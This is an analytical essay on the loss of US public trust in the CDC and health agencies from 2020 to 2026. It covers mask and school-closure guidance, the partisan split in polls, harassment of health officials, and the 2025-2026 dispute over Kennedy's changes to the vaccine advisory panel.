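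In May the CDC told vaccinated people that they could stop wearing masks in most places. Then the more contagious Delta variant spread, and in July an outbreak in Barnstable County, Massachusetts, infected hundreds of vaccinated people. On 27 July the CDC again recommended that vaccinated people wear masks indoors wherever transmission was high. It didn't publish the Barnstable data until three days later, so people at first had to take the new advice on trust. Reason accuses the agency of then exaggerating the risk of infection after vaccination and of wrongly claiming, based on a newspaper graphic, that Delta was as transmissible as chickenpox.

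The vaccines still protected very well against severe illness and death. Weitz's co-author, the geneticist Greg Gibson, suspects the vaccines lost public support partly because people had expected them to prevent infection altogether.

No agency could have avoided changing its advice when Delta arrived. But Walensky could have said in March that vaccination greatly reduced the chance of infection, that nobody yet knew how long this would last, and that a new variant might change it. None of that would have needed correcting in July. On airborne spread, the agencies needed to change their advice sooner, not just word it more cautiously, because people needed to know about ventilation in 2020.

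### School closures: a question of fact and a question of value

By 25 March 2020, all US public schools had stopped teaching in person, affecting 50.8 million students. Hardly anyone could say how many infections and deaths the closures would prevent beyond what other measures already prevented. Pagel recalls in *We are learning the wrong lesson from Covid school closures* that the few countries further into the pandemic had closed schools along with everything else, so their experience didn't show how much closing schools had contributed. Scientists also didn't know whether children had fewer reported cases because they were harder to infect. Pandemic planners had influenza in mind, which spreads readily among children. Even so, the former CDC director Tom Frieden warned on 16 March of "huge societal costs" for what might be little or no health benefit.

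Macedo and Lee, relying on a book by the journalist David Zweig, report that by mid-May 22 European countries had reopened schools, and their education ministers heard that there was no sign of a significant rise in infections. This made the case for indefinite closure much weaker than it had been in March, but it could not prove that reopening would be safe during a winter wave, because infections were falling in much of Europe at the time.

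Suppose everyone accepted an estimate that keeping a city's schools closed for two more months would prevent 20 deaths, nearly all among older people, and set 50,000 children back by several weeks of learning. Two parents could agree on both numbers and still disagree about what to do, if one lives with a grandmother who has lung disease and the other cannot work from home and has a six-year-old who is not learning to read. An epidemiologist can improve the estimate, but has no special authority to tell either parent which loss matters more. The closure also raises a question of fairness, because children bear most of the harm while older people get most of the benefit.

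Official guidance tended to merge scientific findings with judgements about acceptable risk. In February 2021 the CDC tied its advice on reopening schools to the rate of new infections in the surrounding county, and advised middle and high schools in the worst-hit counties to teach remotely unless they could strictly carry out every precaution. Choosing the infection rate at which schools should teach remotely means deciding how much risk is acceptable, but a reader could easily take that threshold for a scientific finding. O'Connor and Weatherall, who defend much of the response, accept that even officials trained in communicating science "struggled to separate" their assessment of the evidence from moral judgements about how people should behave.

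The same problem arose over public gatherings. Reason points out that Frieden, by then outside government, urged a slow reopening in the spring of 2020 and two months later endorsed mass protests against racial injustice, while officials were keeping people from relatives' funerals. The view that the protests were worth the risk is defensible, but it is a moral and political judgment, and mourners had good reason to ask why a health expert should make it.

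Schools reopened largely along party lines. In the 2020–21 school year, the twelve most Republican states had 60% more in-person schooling than the twelve most Democratic ones, according to Macedo and Lee. Lee said at a Harvard event that nearly half of the country's public schools were still closed in March 2021 (Harvard Gazette, 2025). The political scientists Michael Hartney and Leslie Finger found that support for Trump and weak teachers' unions best predicted reopening, while the severity of the local epidemic made almost no difference.

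Macedo and Lee read this as proof that evidence was not driving decisions. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that communities may simply have differed in values and tolerance for risk, which is a normal reason to elect different parties. This explanation may be partly right, but districts with different values should still have responded to a local surge, and they mostly did not.

Presenting a value judgement as science also makes the argument more bitter. *The Masking Debate We Didn't Have*, in The New Atlantis, observes of the quarrel over masks that if science alone settles the matter, anyone who disagrees must be ignorant or acting in bad faith. A parent who wanted schools open could accept every finding about transmission and still be told she was against science, and the easiest reply was to attack the findings.

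### Did experts close off the debate?

Macedo and Lee's larger argument begins before the pandemic, in 2019, when a WHO review rated the evidence for nearly all restrictions on social contact as "very low" in quality and a Johns Hopkins report warned governments about the restrictions' side effects. In March 2020 governments adopted such restrictions anyway, and many experts who had doubted them came to support them. Macedo and Lee argue that those experts then treated continuing doubt as a moral failing.

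Their main example is the Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020. In it, three academics from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford proposed protecting the vulnerable while letting everyone else live normally and build up immunity. Collins, the NIH director, emailed Fauci about "three fringe epidemiologists" and asked for a "quick and devastating" published rebuttal. YouTube removed a video in which another Stanford scientist, John Ioannidis, questioned lockdowns.

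They also argue that the restrictions had no proven benefit that would offset their harms. By April 2021, Republican and Democratic states had followed different policies for almost a year, yet their deaths per head barely differed. A gap opened only after vaccines became available, and by January 2023 mortality was nearly 30% higher in Republican-leaning states, where fewer people were vaccinated.

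Parmet gives the fullest reply to Macedo and Lee. She agrees that Collins and Fauci's efforts to quell the debate were troubling, but she doubts that experts had the power Macedo and Lee say they had. Governors decided how strict the rules were, most governors were Republicans, and by the summer of 2020 most of them were closer to the declaration's position than to its critics'. She also remembers many academic discussions of the costs, contrary to the claim that nobody would discuss them. The declaration never explained how to shield the more than 176 million Americans who had a condition that put them at high risk. Parmet also faults Macedo and Lee for saying little about how Trump and conservative media narrowed the options, for instance by discouraging masks, which might have replaced stricter measures.

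Other critics dispute the comparison of states. Adam Gaffney, a critical care physician, writes in Boston Review that influenza and similar viruses almost disappeared in the pandemic's first year, so reduced contact must have slowed the coronavirus too. One study of blood donors found that four in five Americans had not caught it by May 2021. Many of them were vaccinated before they were infected, and Gaffney believes the delay saved lives. Parmet cites a 2024 study by the economist Christopher Ruhm that linked state restrictions to fewer deaths. She adds that infections cross state lines, which makes any comparison between neighbouring states less reliable.

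Macedo and Lee reply that they called the restrictions unproven, not useless. They cite an analysis of 181 countries that used nearly 100,000 statistical models and found no consistent pattern, and they suggest that the new virus may have crowded out other viruses. Gaffney's evidence does make it likely that keeping people apart saved lives, but it cannot show how much of the effect came from legal orders, since many people stayed at home without being told to. Voluntary caution also weakens Macedo and Lee's comparisons, because if people in states with loose rules were careful anyway, the comparisons would hide a real benefit of caution.

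O'Connor and Weatherall make a different objection, that a decision can turn out badly without having been a bad one at the time. In March 2020 hospitals in northern Italy and New York were overwhelmed, and data from a cruise ship suggested that more than 1% of infections were fatal. By late April 80% of Americans approved of stay-at-home orders. This is a good defence of the first closures but a much weaker one of keeping schools shut into 2021, and O'Connor and Weatherall themselves call school closures a persuasive example of a poor outcome.

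There is strong evidence that leading officials tried to discredit dissenters, but only weak evidence that they closed the debate. The Great Barrington Declaration drew enormous attention, and Jay Bhattacharya, who co-wrote it, went on to direct the NIH. Still, the attempt gave people who already doubted the agencies a reason to think that official unanimity was partly for show.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests about who should weigh the harms of restrictions. Macedo and Lee want experts to stay within their expertise. Parmet writes that epidemiologists have no special knowledge of the legal and ethical implications of restrictions, and that other people must also inform policy. She notes that modellers who counted only infections and deaths may have been doing what Macedo and Lee ask. If so, the people at fault were those who treated a model's output as a decision.

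### What the CDC admitted, and whether candour helps

In April 2022 Walensky ordered a review of the CDC. James Macrae, an official from another part of HHS, led the main inquiry and interviewed about 120 people inside and outside the agency. When the results came out in August, Walensky told staff that they were responsible for "some pretty dramatic, pretty public mistakes, from testing to data to communications", according to Evans, a medical journalist.

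In its published summary, the CDC concedes that it released findings too slowly, partly because it rewarded staff for publishing papers more than for practical results. Guidance was often long, with so many caveats and footnotes that they obscured its main message. Sometimes the agency published the scientific justification after the guidance. Staff joined the emergency response for 30 to 60 days, then left with the experience they had gained.

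Macrae recommended that the CDC regularly tell the public what it knew and did not know, use standard wording to warn that advice might change, and consider rating its confidence in each finding. He also wanted staff to draw up at least two options for any guidance, with the benefits and harms of each, before recommending one. That would have made the trade-off over schools explicit, at least inside the agency. But the review treated the CDC's problems mainly as ones of speed, organization and clarity, and did not reassess whether the advice on masks, distance or schools had been right. Macrae also urged the CDC to speak "with a unified voice", which is hard to do candidly when its own scientists disagree.

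Experiments suggest that admitting uncertainty reduces trust only a little, though officials who leave out their doubts often fear otherwise. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) describe five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Some participants saw a plain figure on a subject such as immigration, and others saw the same figure with a note of its uncertainty. Trust in the numbers and their source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was put in words rather than as a numerical range.

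Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2020) tested a situation closer to the CDC's in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*. In their survey experiments on COVID-19 projections, playing down uncertainty increased support for using the science at first, but a later reversal could weaken that gain or even reduce trust. All these studies measured reactions to a few short texts, so they cannot show what effect two years of candour would have had while politicians and commentators were attacking the agency.

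Candour can also make people less likely to do what officials want. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, surveyed more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it, but it left them trusting health authorities more than vague reassurance did. A frank message about masks in February 2020 might likewise have led more people to buy them while hospitals were running short. Officials who called masks ineffective avoided some of that risk, but five weeks later they had to ask the same public to cover their faces.

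## How trust in the agencies split by party

Hardly anyone in 2020 read a CDC study on masks, and the emails about the agency's weekly reports stayed private for months. Most Americans heard about the agencies' errors, and the pressure on them, from politicians, presenters and friends, who usually added their own opinions, which increasingly depended on their party.

### How partisan cues work

Most people don't have the time or training to work out whether the CDC is right about airborne spread. Finding out what a trusted politician thinks is much easier. Relying on that politician's view can be sensible, because a voter who shares the politician's values might well reach the same view after studying the question. It goes wrong when the politician is mistaken or has a stake in the answer, which the voter usually can't detect.

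The political scientist John Zaller gave the best-known account of this in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that people tend to reject messages from the other side, but only if they follow politics closely enough to recognize where a message comes from. In his account, the opinions of the two parties' supporters move together while their leaders agree and diverge once the leaders disagree, most of all among the supporters who pay the most attention.

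Experiments show that party cues can outweigh a policy's content. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen gave American students a description of either a generous or a harsh welfare policy. When the description didn't mention the parties, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the harsh one. When it said which party supported the policy, students mostly followed their own party, whatever the policy contained. They denied that this had influenced them but thought it would influence other people. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock found that when people were given a lot of detail about a policy, the detail affected their views at least as much as the party cue did. Cues should therefore matter most when people have little other information, as with a new virus.

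Two experiments tested how politicians' endorsements affected COVID-19 vaccination. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, Sophia Pink and colleagues (2021) showed vaccine endorsements by politicians to unvaccinated Republicans. Intentions to get vaccinated were about 7% higher among those who saw endorsements by Republicans than among those who saw endorsements by Democrats. Bradley Larsen and colleagues (2023) measured actual vaccinations in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*. In October 2021 they spent $100,000 on YouTube advertisements that showed Trump recommending the vaccine, and chose at random which low-vaccination counties would see them. They estimated that the advertisements led to about 100 extra vaccinations per county, but if the advertisements had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least that large about one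 time in ten.

A leader also cannot easily undo a cue. When Trump recommended vaccination at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, part of the crowd booed him. By then many of his supporters had heard the opposite from other people they trusted.

*The Sad State of Trust in the CDC and FDA* (Altman, 2025) reports a poll in which 74% of Republicans trusted Trump to provide reliable information about vaccines, about the same share as trusted their child's paediatrician. Altman, who heads the health policy organization KFF, takes this as a sign that many people treat any question as a test of party loyalty. If so, polls about trust in the CDC also partly measure loyalty, and some people who tell pollsters they distrust the agency may still follow its advice.

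### What the surveys found up to 2024

Several organizations have tracked opinion of the CDC since 2020, each asking about something slightly different. *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024* (Melchinger, Omer and colleagues, 2025) has one of the earliest starting points. The researchers asked the same question of four separate online samples of roughly 700 to 850 adults, recruited by quota to match the census. Respondents rated their confidence in each public health body from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as high confidence.

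In the first week of February 2020, 82% of respondents had high confidence in the CDC. This fell to 68% by early May and 56% in June 2022. It reached 60% in September 2024, a rise too small to distinguish from chance. More than half of the loss had happened by May 2020. By then the public already knew about the faulty test kits and the change of advice on masks, but Trump's public attack on the "deep state" at the FDA came three months later. The study doesn't break down its results by party, so it can't show which party's supporters lost confidence first. Its respondents also joined online panels for small payments, and they may differ from the general public.

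Between 2022 and 2024, confidence rose by 19% in local health departments and by 5% in people's own doctors. By the end, confidence in local departments was slightly above its February 2020 level, while confidence in doctors was slightly below. Confidence in the FDA barely changed over the whole period, despite the pressure on the agency.

The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research group, used a stronger design over a shorter period. According to HealthDay (2021), RAND polled more than 2,000 Americans in May 2020 and most of them again in October, so a change in their answers is unlikely to come from a change in the sample. Average trust in the CDC fell from 7.6 to 7.0 on a scale from 0 to 10. The American Council on Science and Health's *Every Picture Tells a Story* reports a fall of 0.8 points among potential Trump voters and 0.3 among likely Biden voters. Trust among White and Hispanic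 respondents dropped to about the level of Black respondents, who had trusted the CDC less in May.

Unusually, Trump's supporters were losing trust in the CDC while their own president was in office. Many of the cues to distrust the agency came from the president and his allies, who had authority over it.

KFF has the best-known long series on trust in the CDC. Its *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* (2025) reports that the share of people with "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of trust in the agency as a source of reliable information fell from 85% in March 2020 to 57% in July 2025. Republicans account for most of the fall. The share of Republicans who trusted the CDC dropped from 90% to 40% by September 2023, when 88% of Democrats still trusted it.

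KFF changed the subject of its question over time, however, from the new coronavirus to COVID-19 vaccines and then to vaccines in general. Someone might trust the CDC to track an outbreak but not to advise on a child's vaccines, so some of the 28-point fall may reflect that change. In slides from March 2026, KFF warns about the changes in wording. The 48-point gap between the parties in September 2023 is safer evidence because everyone in that survey answered the same question.

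Other polling series show that trust had stopped falling by 2022. Since February 2022, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health has asked people how much they trust the CDC's recommendations "to improve health in general". *One Year In* (2026), by the school and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports that the share who trusted them a great deal or somewhat stayed at around 75% until spring 2025. Gallup's series, which goes back to 2003, measures the share of people who think the CDC is doing an excellent or good job. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) puts that share at 64% in 2019 and 40% in both 2021 and 2024. Among Republicans, it fell from 70% in 2019 to 16% in 2021.

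The Harvard and Gallup figures for these years are 35 points apart but compatible, because a person may think the CDC did a poor job in the pandemic and still trust its advice on diabetes. Joining the series into one line would exaggerate the decline. KFF's 85% for March 2020 and Gallup's 26% for September 2026 are 59 points apart, but Gallup's own rating fell by 38 points between 2019 and 2026.

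### The reasons people gave

In February 2022 a Harvard-led team asked 4,208 adults why they trusted or distrusted the health agencies, and published the results in *Health Affairs* a year later. According to Axios' *Survey finds concern of political influence leads lack of trust*, 74% of those with low trust in the CDC believed politics influenced its recommendations, and 60% believed private industry did. They also complained that the advice was inconsistent. Among people with high trust, 94% said the CDC followed valid research and 92% said it had expertise.

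"Political influence" could mean Trump's appointees demanding changes to the weekly reports or a teachers' union supplying wording for school guidance, but it could also mean much less plausible things. *The role of conspiracy mindset in reducing support for child vaccination* measured belief that CDC officials had exaggerated the danger of the virus to damage Trump's presidency, and that FDA officials had delayed treatments until after the election. People who believed one of these claims tended to believe the other. Trump had made a similar accusation against the FDA, so some of those respondents were probably repeating what he said.

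Others blamed the administration for the CDC's troubles. *Understanding the Public Discussion About the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention* analysed Twitter posts from 2020 and found that they peaked after the announcement that hospitals would send COVID-19 data to the Trump administration rather than the CDC. Most of those posts opposed the change. Twitter users are not typical Americans, but their posts show that interference could reduce trust in the CDC, including among people who supported it.

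People's stated reasons for distrusting the CDC are weak evidence of the actual causes, because someone who turned against it for partisan reasons may later choose a more respectable explanation from a list. Health professionals are a useful check, since they rely less on politicians to judge the agency's advice. *Changes in vaccine attitudes and recommendations among US Healthcare Personnel* found that the share with high trust in the CDC fell from 79% to 73% between September 2021 and January 2023, with the largest drop among pharmacists. The six-point loss suggests that the agency's performance mattered as well as party, but it is small compared with the change among Republicans.

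### What the Postal Service comparison can show

RAND's interviewers also asked about the US Postal Service and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Between May and October 2020, the Postal Service's average score rose 0.8 points to 7.7, and FEMA's rose 0.3 points to 6.7. According to OrthoAtlanta's *Public Lost Trust in CDC During COVID Crisis*, the researchers found that opinions of the CDC had become strongly political, but opinions of the other two agencies had not.

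Trump called the Postal Service "a joke" in April 2020 and spent the summer claiming that voting by mail would lead to fraud, while cost-cutting under a new postmaster general slowed deliveries. If a president's attacks were enough to destroy trust in an agency, trust in the Postal Service should have fallen, at least among his supporters. The comparison also makes it unlikely that Americans were simply losing faith in the whole federal government during those months.

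It can't show that attacks on the CDC did no harm. Most people can judge for themselves whether the post arrives, but they have no such check on a claim about how a virus spreads. In Zaller's and Bullock's terms, they had much less to weigh against a hostile cue about the CDC. The Postal Service also didn't ask anyone to wear a mask or keep a child at home. RAND first interviewed people in May, after the test kits had failed and the advice on masks had changed, so its figures don't capture the immediate effect of either error.

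Local health departments come closest to a fair comparison, because they gave similar advice but attracted fewer attacks from national politicians. Trust in them had recovered by 2024 in the surveys by Melchinger and colleagues, which fits the idea that national attacks did lasting damage to trust in the CDC. But Altman reports that in KFF's spring 2025 poll, 83% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans trusted their local department on vaccines, so Republicans seem to have objected partly to the advice itself.

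Political attacks probably contributed to the CDC's loss of trust among Republicans, since they would normally have trusted the agency more under a president of their own party. No one has yet separated the effect of the attacks from the effects of the agency's errors and the burdens people blamed on it.

The Postal Service was Gallup's top-rated agency in 2023, with 62% according to Gallup's *Government Agency Ratings Remain Largely Negative* (2023), and again in 2026, with 58%. In 2025, though, Democrats rated it significantly higher than Republicans did, according to Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025). In the same poll, FEMA, which had rated well in 2020, was down 20 points in a single year, a larger drop than the CDC's.

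### Democrats lose trust in 2025 and 2026

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025 and soon replaced much of the CDC's leadership. By April, the share of Democrats who trusted the CDC on vaccines had fallen to 70%, from 88% in 2023, according to a KFF poll reported in CIDRAP's *US poll finds shifting vaccine trust amid health agency overhauls*. Republicans' trust had risen by about 10 points.

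The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found the same turn in a panel survey it has run since April 2021. The center asks respondents how confident they are that an agency is "providing the public with trustworthy information about matters concerning public health" (until January 2023, the question was about preventing and treating COVID-19). In every wave from 2021 to September 2024, between 87% and 94% of Democrats and Democratic leaners were confident in the CDC, the FDA and the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research. By August 2025, only 65% to 70% were (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2025). Republicans' confidence in the CDC and the FDA rose slightly, by about a quarter as much as Democrats' confidence fell.

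Annenberg's director, Kathleen Hall Jamieson, told The Washington Times (2025) that the decline came from Democrats who had thought more highly of the agencies under a Democratic president. That is true, but the change of president can't explain the whole fall in 2025, because Democrats had been willing to trust the CDC under Trump in 2020, even though they disliked him. Most Democrats viewed it favourably that March, and likely Biden voters' trust in it barely fell over the summer.

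In January 2026 the CDC reduced the number of diseases for which it recommended vaccinating all children, and Kennedy predicted that this would "rebuild trust in public health". KFF (2026) polled 1,426 adults in the following weeks. Among those who had heard at least something about the change, 53% said it made them trust the health agencies less and 14% said it made them trust them more. Of the Democrats in this group, 80% said it made them trust the agencies less, while about half of the Republicans said it made no difference. Even supporters of Kennedy's "Make America Healthy Again" movement were almost evenly divided, with 28% trusting the agencies more and 27% trusting them less.

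Democratic politicians and medical associations were attacking the policy changes at the same time, so these answers reflect both those cues and people's own judgement of the changes. Republicans' answers in 2021 were a similar mix of cues and people's own objections to real errors.

Three polls from 2026 that give figures by party disagree about which party now trusts the CDC more:

| Poll | What it counts | All adults | Democrats | Republicans |
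|---|---|---|---|---|
| KFF, January | A great deal or a fair amount of trust in the CDC for reliable vaccine information | 47% | 55% | 43% |
| Harvard and de Beaumont, March | Trust in the CDC's health recommendations, a great deal or somewhat | 50% | 34% | 67% |
| Gallup, September, as reported by Adkins | The CDC is doing an excellent or good job | 26% | 20% | 32% |

Gallup counts independents who lean towards a party as part of that party, while the other two polls report independents separately. KFF's margin of error for each party is six points, far too small to explain the difference from Harvard's poll. What each poll asked about probably matters more. Republicans who are suspicious of the CDC on vaccines may accept its advice on health in general. Democrats may read "recommendations" as the decisions of Kennedy's appointees, and "information" as the work of the scientists under them.

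The public distinguishes between career scientists at the health agencies and the agencies' leaders. In February 2026, 67% were confident in the scientists and only 43% in the leaders (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). If the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics disagreed about vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B, 42% would follow the academy and 11% the CDC, though about a third were unsure.

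The most recent polls suggest the steepest part of the fall may be over. KFF's polling dashboard, updated in July 2026, shows that about half of adults trust the CDC, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 61% of respondents were confident in the agency in August, down from 72% in September 2024 but about the same as in February. The share who were "very confident" had dropped from 29% to 13%. *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026) reports that 47% viewed the CDC favourably and 39% unfavourably in a survey of 5,062 adults that ended on 4 October. Gallup's rating was still falling, from 31% in 2025 to a record low of 26%, but only about 600 people answered that question, so the five-point drop could be chance.

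Trust in the agencies is again about equal in both parties, but it was high in 2020 and is now lower. In January 2026, only 38% of adults had at least some confidence that the health agencies based their decisions on science rather than officials' personal views, and only 34% that they acted without outside interference. Democrats and Republicans were fewer than ten points apart on both questions. Trust in other health authorities also fell between spring 2025 and spring 2026, from 80% to 66% for state health departments and from 82% to 70% for local ones, according to Harvard and de Beaumont.

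### Vaccination and deaths

*Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a survey of 443,455 adults across all 50 states, found that trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024, and that people with less trust were less likely to have had COVID-19 vaccines or boosters. This is a correlation, and causation could run both ways, since someone who has refused a vaccine has a motive to distrust the doctor who recommended it. Question wording also matters. When Annenberg asks about people's *own* doctor or nurse, nearly nine in ten are confident, and that share has hardly changed since 2023.

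The party split over vaccines is widest for COVID-19 vaccines, which caused the political fight. In KFF's January 2026 poll, 79% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were confident that COVID-19 vaccines were safe for children, while at least 80% of each party were confident about the polio and measles vaccines. But the share of Republican and Republican-leaning parents who said they had skipped or delayed some childhood vaccines doubled from 13% in 2023 to 26% in January 2025, according to CIDRAP's *Poll*. In a spring 2026 poll that the de Beaumont Foundation (2026) helped to run, 91% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans still thought schools should require vaccination.

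The most direct evidence on deaths comes from Jacob Wallace, Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jason Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters in Florida and Ohio During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. They matched about 538,000 deaths between 2018 and 2021 to voter registration records. They used the years before the pandemic to estimate how many deaths to expect among each party's voters, adjusting for age and county, and counted any deaths above that number as excess.

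Republicans and Democrats had about the same excess death rates until all adults could get a vaccine in the spring of 2021. Afterwards the Republican rate was 43% higher. That was a difference of about eight deaths for every 100 that would have occurred in a normal period, because the 43% applies only to excess deaths, not to all deaths. The gap was larger in counties with lower vaccination rates.

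Republicans and Democrats behaved differently about masks and gatherings throughout 2020, but no gap in deaths appeared until vaccines were widely available. Vaccination is therefore the most likely explanation, which also agrees with Macedo and Lee's comparison of states. But the researchers did not know which individuals had been vaccinated. Their data covered only two states and stopped at the end of 2021, and most of the gap came from Ohio.

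These studies also don't show that distrust of the CDC in particular caused the deaths. A Republican in Ohio might have refused the vaccine because a favourite presenter warned against it, or because nobody at church had taken it, without thinking about the CDC. To show that losing trust in the agency led to deaths, researchers would have to track the same people's trust, vaccination and health over several years, which these studies did not do.

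## How the agencies lost staff, leaders and their standing as the single source of advice

In 2020, someone angry about a closed school or a mask rule could confront the county health officer much more easily than anyone at the CDC. The officer had often signed the order, spoke at public meetings and lived nearby.

### Threats and departures in local health departments

*Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials* (Julie Ward and colleagues, *American Journal of Public Health*, 2022) combined a national survey of several hundred local health departments with news reports from March 2020 to January 2021. Of the departments, 57% reported at least one experience of harassment, and together they reported 1,499. Over the same eleven months, 222 state and local health officials left their posts, and 36% of those departures came alongside reports of harassment.

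We can't tell from these figures whether harassment drove the officials out. Some left because they were exhausted or ready to retire, others because a county board wanted someone more compliant, and one person could have had all of these reasons. The count begins in March 2020, so there is no ordinary year to compare it with, and some turnover is normal among the heads of the country's more than two thousand local health departments. Jonathon Leider and colleagues (2023) found in *Health Affairs* that nearly half of all state and local public health employees left between 2017 and 2021, and that the losses had started before the pandemic. News reports miss people who leave quietly, though, so the true number of departures was probably higher than 222.

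Whatever their causes, the departures affected many people. The Associated Press and Kaiser Health News calculated that by December 2020, one American in eight lived in a place that had lost its local health chief during the pandemic.

Leaders were harassed more often than their staff. *US Adults' Beliefs About Harassing or Threatening Public Health Officials* cites a 2021 survey in which 23% of public health workers had felt bullied, threatened or harassed because of their jobs, and other surveys in which about 40% of leaders reported harassment. In the study's own polling, the share of adults who thought business closures justified harassing health officials rose from 20% in November 2020 to 25% the following summer.

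Health officials faced threats and violence as well as rudeness. *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States*, which sorts published accounts from 2020 to 2023, lists 28 violent threats from members of the public, ten threats to officials' families and eight acts of violence. One man asked a sheriff for weapons and a place to fight a duel with a health officer he had never met. A driver twice tried to force an official off the road at more than 70 miles an hour. Elected politicians, including state legislators, also harassed officials. In *A qualitative analysis of public health officials' experience in California during COVID-19*, a health officer described people who stood outside the officer's house every week and shouted to the children that their parent was a murderer.

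On 8 August 2025, a 30-year-old man from the Atlanta suburbs fired hundreds of rounds at the CDC's headquarters from across the street. He killed a police officer, David Rose, and then himself. No CDC employee was hurt, but bullets hit several buildings where people were working. Investigators found writings in which the gunman blamed a COVID-19 vaccine for his poor health.

Later that month, more than 750 current and former employees of the health department, HHS, wrote to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and to Congress. They argued that Kennedy had endangered them by spreading false claims about vaccines and by calling the CDC a "cesspool of corruption". HHS replied that the signatories were politicizing the act of a suicidal man. Nobody can trace the gunman's decision to Kennedy's words, and his belief about the vaccine was common well before Kennedy took office. But the staff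 now had reason to think they faced the same troubles that local officials had faced in 2020.

### Kennedy's new vaccine advisers

Kennedy had campaigned against vaccines long before the pandemic, but he defended his changes at the CDC largely by citing the pandemic response. In *The Wall Street Journal* in September 2025, he listed cloth masks for toddlers, the six-foot rule, long school closures and boosters for healthy children as reasons the agency had lost the public's trust. Several people who took senior posts under him had become known for criticizing those policies. Jay Bhattacharya and Martin Kulldorff, who co-wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, became director of the NIH and a member of ACIP, the vaccine advisory panel, respectively.

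On 9 June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of ACIP. He said the panel would no longer be a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", according to California Insider's *Judge Blocks Appointees to RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel*. In a statement quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *CDC clears path for 2nd vaccine advisory panel overhaul*, he said HHS was "prioritizing the restoration of public trust above any specific pro- or anti-vaccine agenda". Kennedy also complained that the Biden administration had appointed every member, and that without dismissals the Trump administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028.

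The complaint about appointments is fair on democratic grounds, but the charge of corruption is weaker. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in August 2025 that the share of ACIP members declaring a conflict of interest had fallen from 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Declarations don't show conflicts that members hide, or a habit of thinking like the industry, but Kennedy offered little evidence of either.

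Kennedy named the first replacements two days after the dismissals. In his *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the federal judge Brian Murphy describes ACIP's previous selection process, which took about two years and involved a wide call for candidates, letters of recommendation, checks for conflicts of interest and review by a steering committee. Kennedy's process took less than four months, even on the most generous reading.

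The new panel soon voted to change federal vaccine advice, and the CDC adopted the changes. In June 2025 the panel voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. In September it voted to move COVID-19 vaccines from "routine" to "shared clinical decision-making", in which doctor and patient discuss whether to vaccinate, with no default in favour. In December it voted 8 to 3 to end the routine newborn dose of hepatitis B vaccine when the mother has tested negative for the virus, and to leave the decision to parents.

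The largest change came on 5 January 2026, when Jim O'Neill, Kennedy's deputy and the CDC's acting director, cut the number of vaccinations recommended as routine for children from seventeen to eleven. He decided this without the panel, whose job was to examine the evidence for each vaccine. Trump had told HHS to bring the schedule closer to those of other countries, and O'Neill cited discussions with health officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark. Comparing schedules is reasonable, since they differ among wealthy countries.

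### The court order and the standstill

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025. On 16 March 2026 Murphy suspended the January schedule, the three votes and the appointments of thirteen of the panel's fifteen members. He relied on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires advisory panels to be fairly balanced for the work they do. He found that only six of the fifteen members had any meaningful experience with vaccines. The government replied that all the members had advanced degrees and a wide range of clinical and research experience. Murphy accepted that many were experts in fields such as psychiatry or emergency medicine, but the panel did not advise on those fields.

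Murphy's ruling was preliminary: he found that the plaintiffs were likely to win, but noted that the government might still produce better evidence of its appointees' qualifications. The order didn't reinstate the 17 members Kennedy had dismissed, so it left the panel with too few people to vote.

Isaac Belfer, a government lawyer, told Murphy that the plaintiffs wanted the court to "supervise vaccine policy indefinitely". In the *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026), the government also complained that it had asked Murphy to block only as many appointments as would cure any imbalance. Murphy faulted nine members by name in his opinion, but his order blocked thirteen. At the appeal hearing in Boston on 6 October, the chief judge, David Barron, also had doubts about the order's reach, saying it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address" (Raymond, 2026,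 *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). The administration had chosen not to appeal Murphy's suspension of the new schedule or of the votes.

ACIP did not meet in the months after the ruling, and the CDC cancelled one meeting after another. By September 2026, the FDA had approved mFlusiva, the first mRNA flu vaccine, for adults aged 50 to 64 (Williams, 2026, *FDA approves first mRNA flu vaccine*). The CDC broke with long practice by making no recommendation on who should get it. Stobbe (2026), in *CDC vaccine recommendations are at a standstill*, blames both Kennedy's campaign and the lawsuits against it. He mentions the loss of public discussion about whether solid evidence supports giving children fewer shots, a question that people in both parties might have wanted answered.

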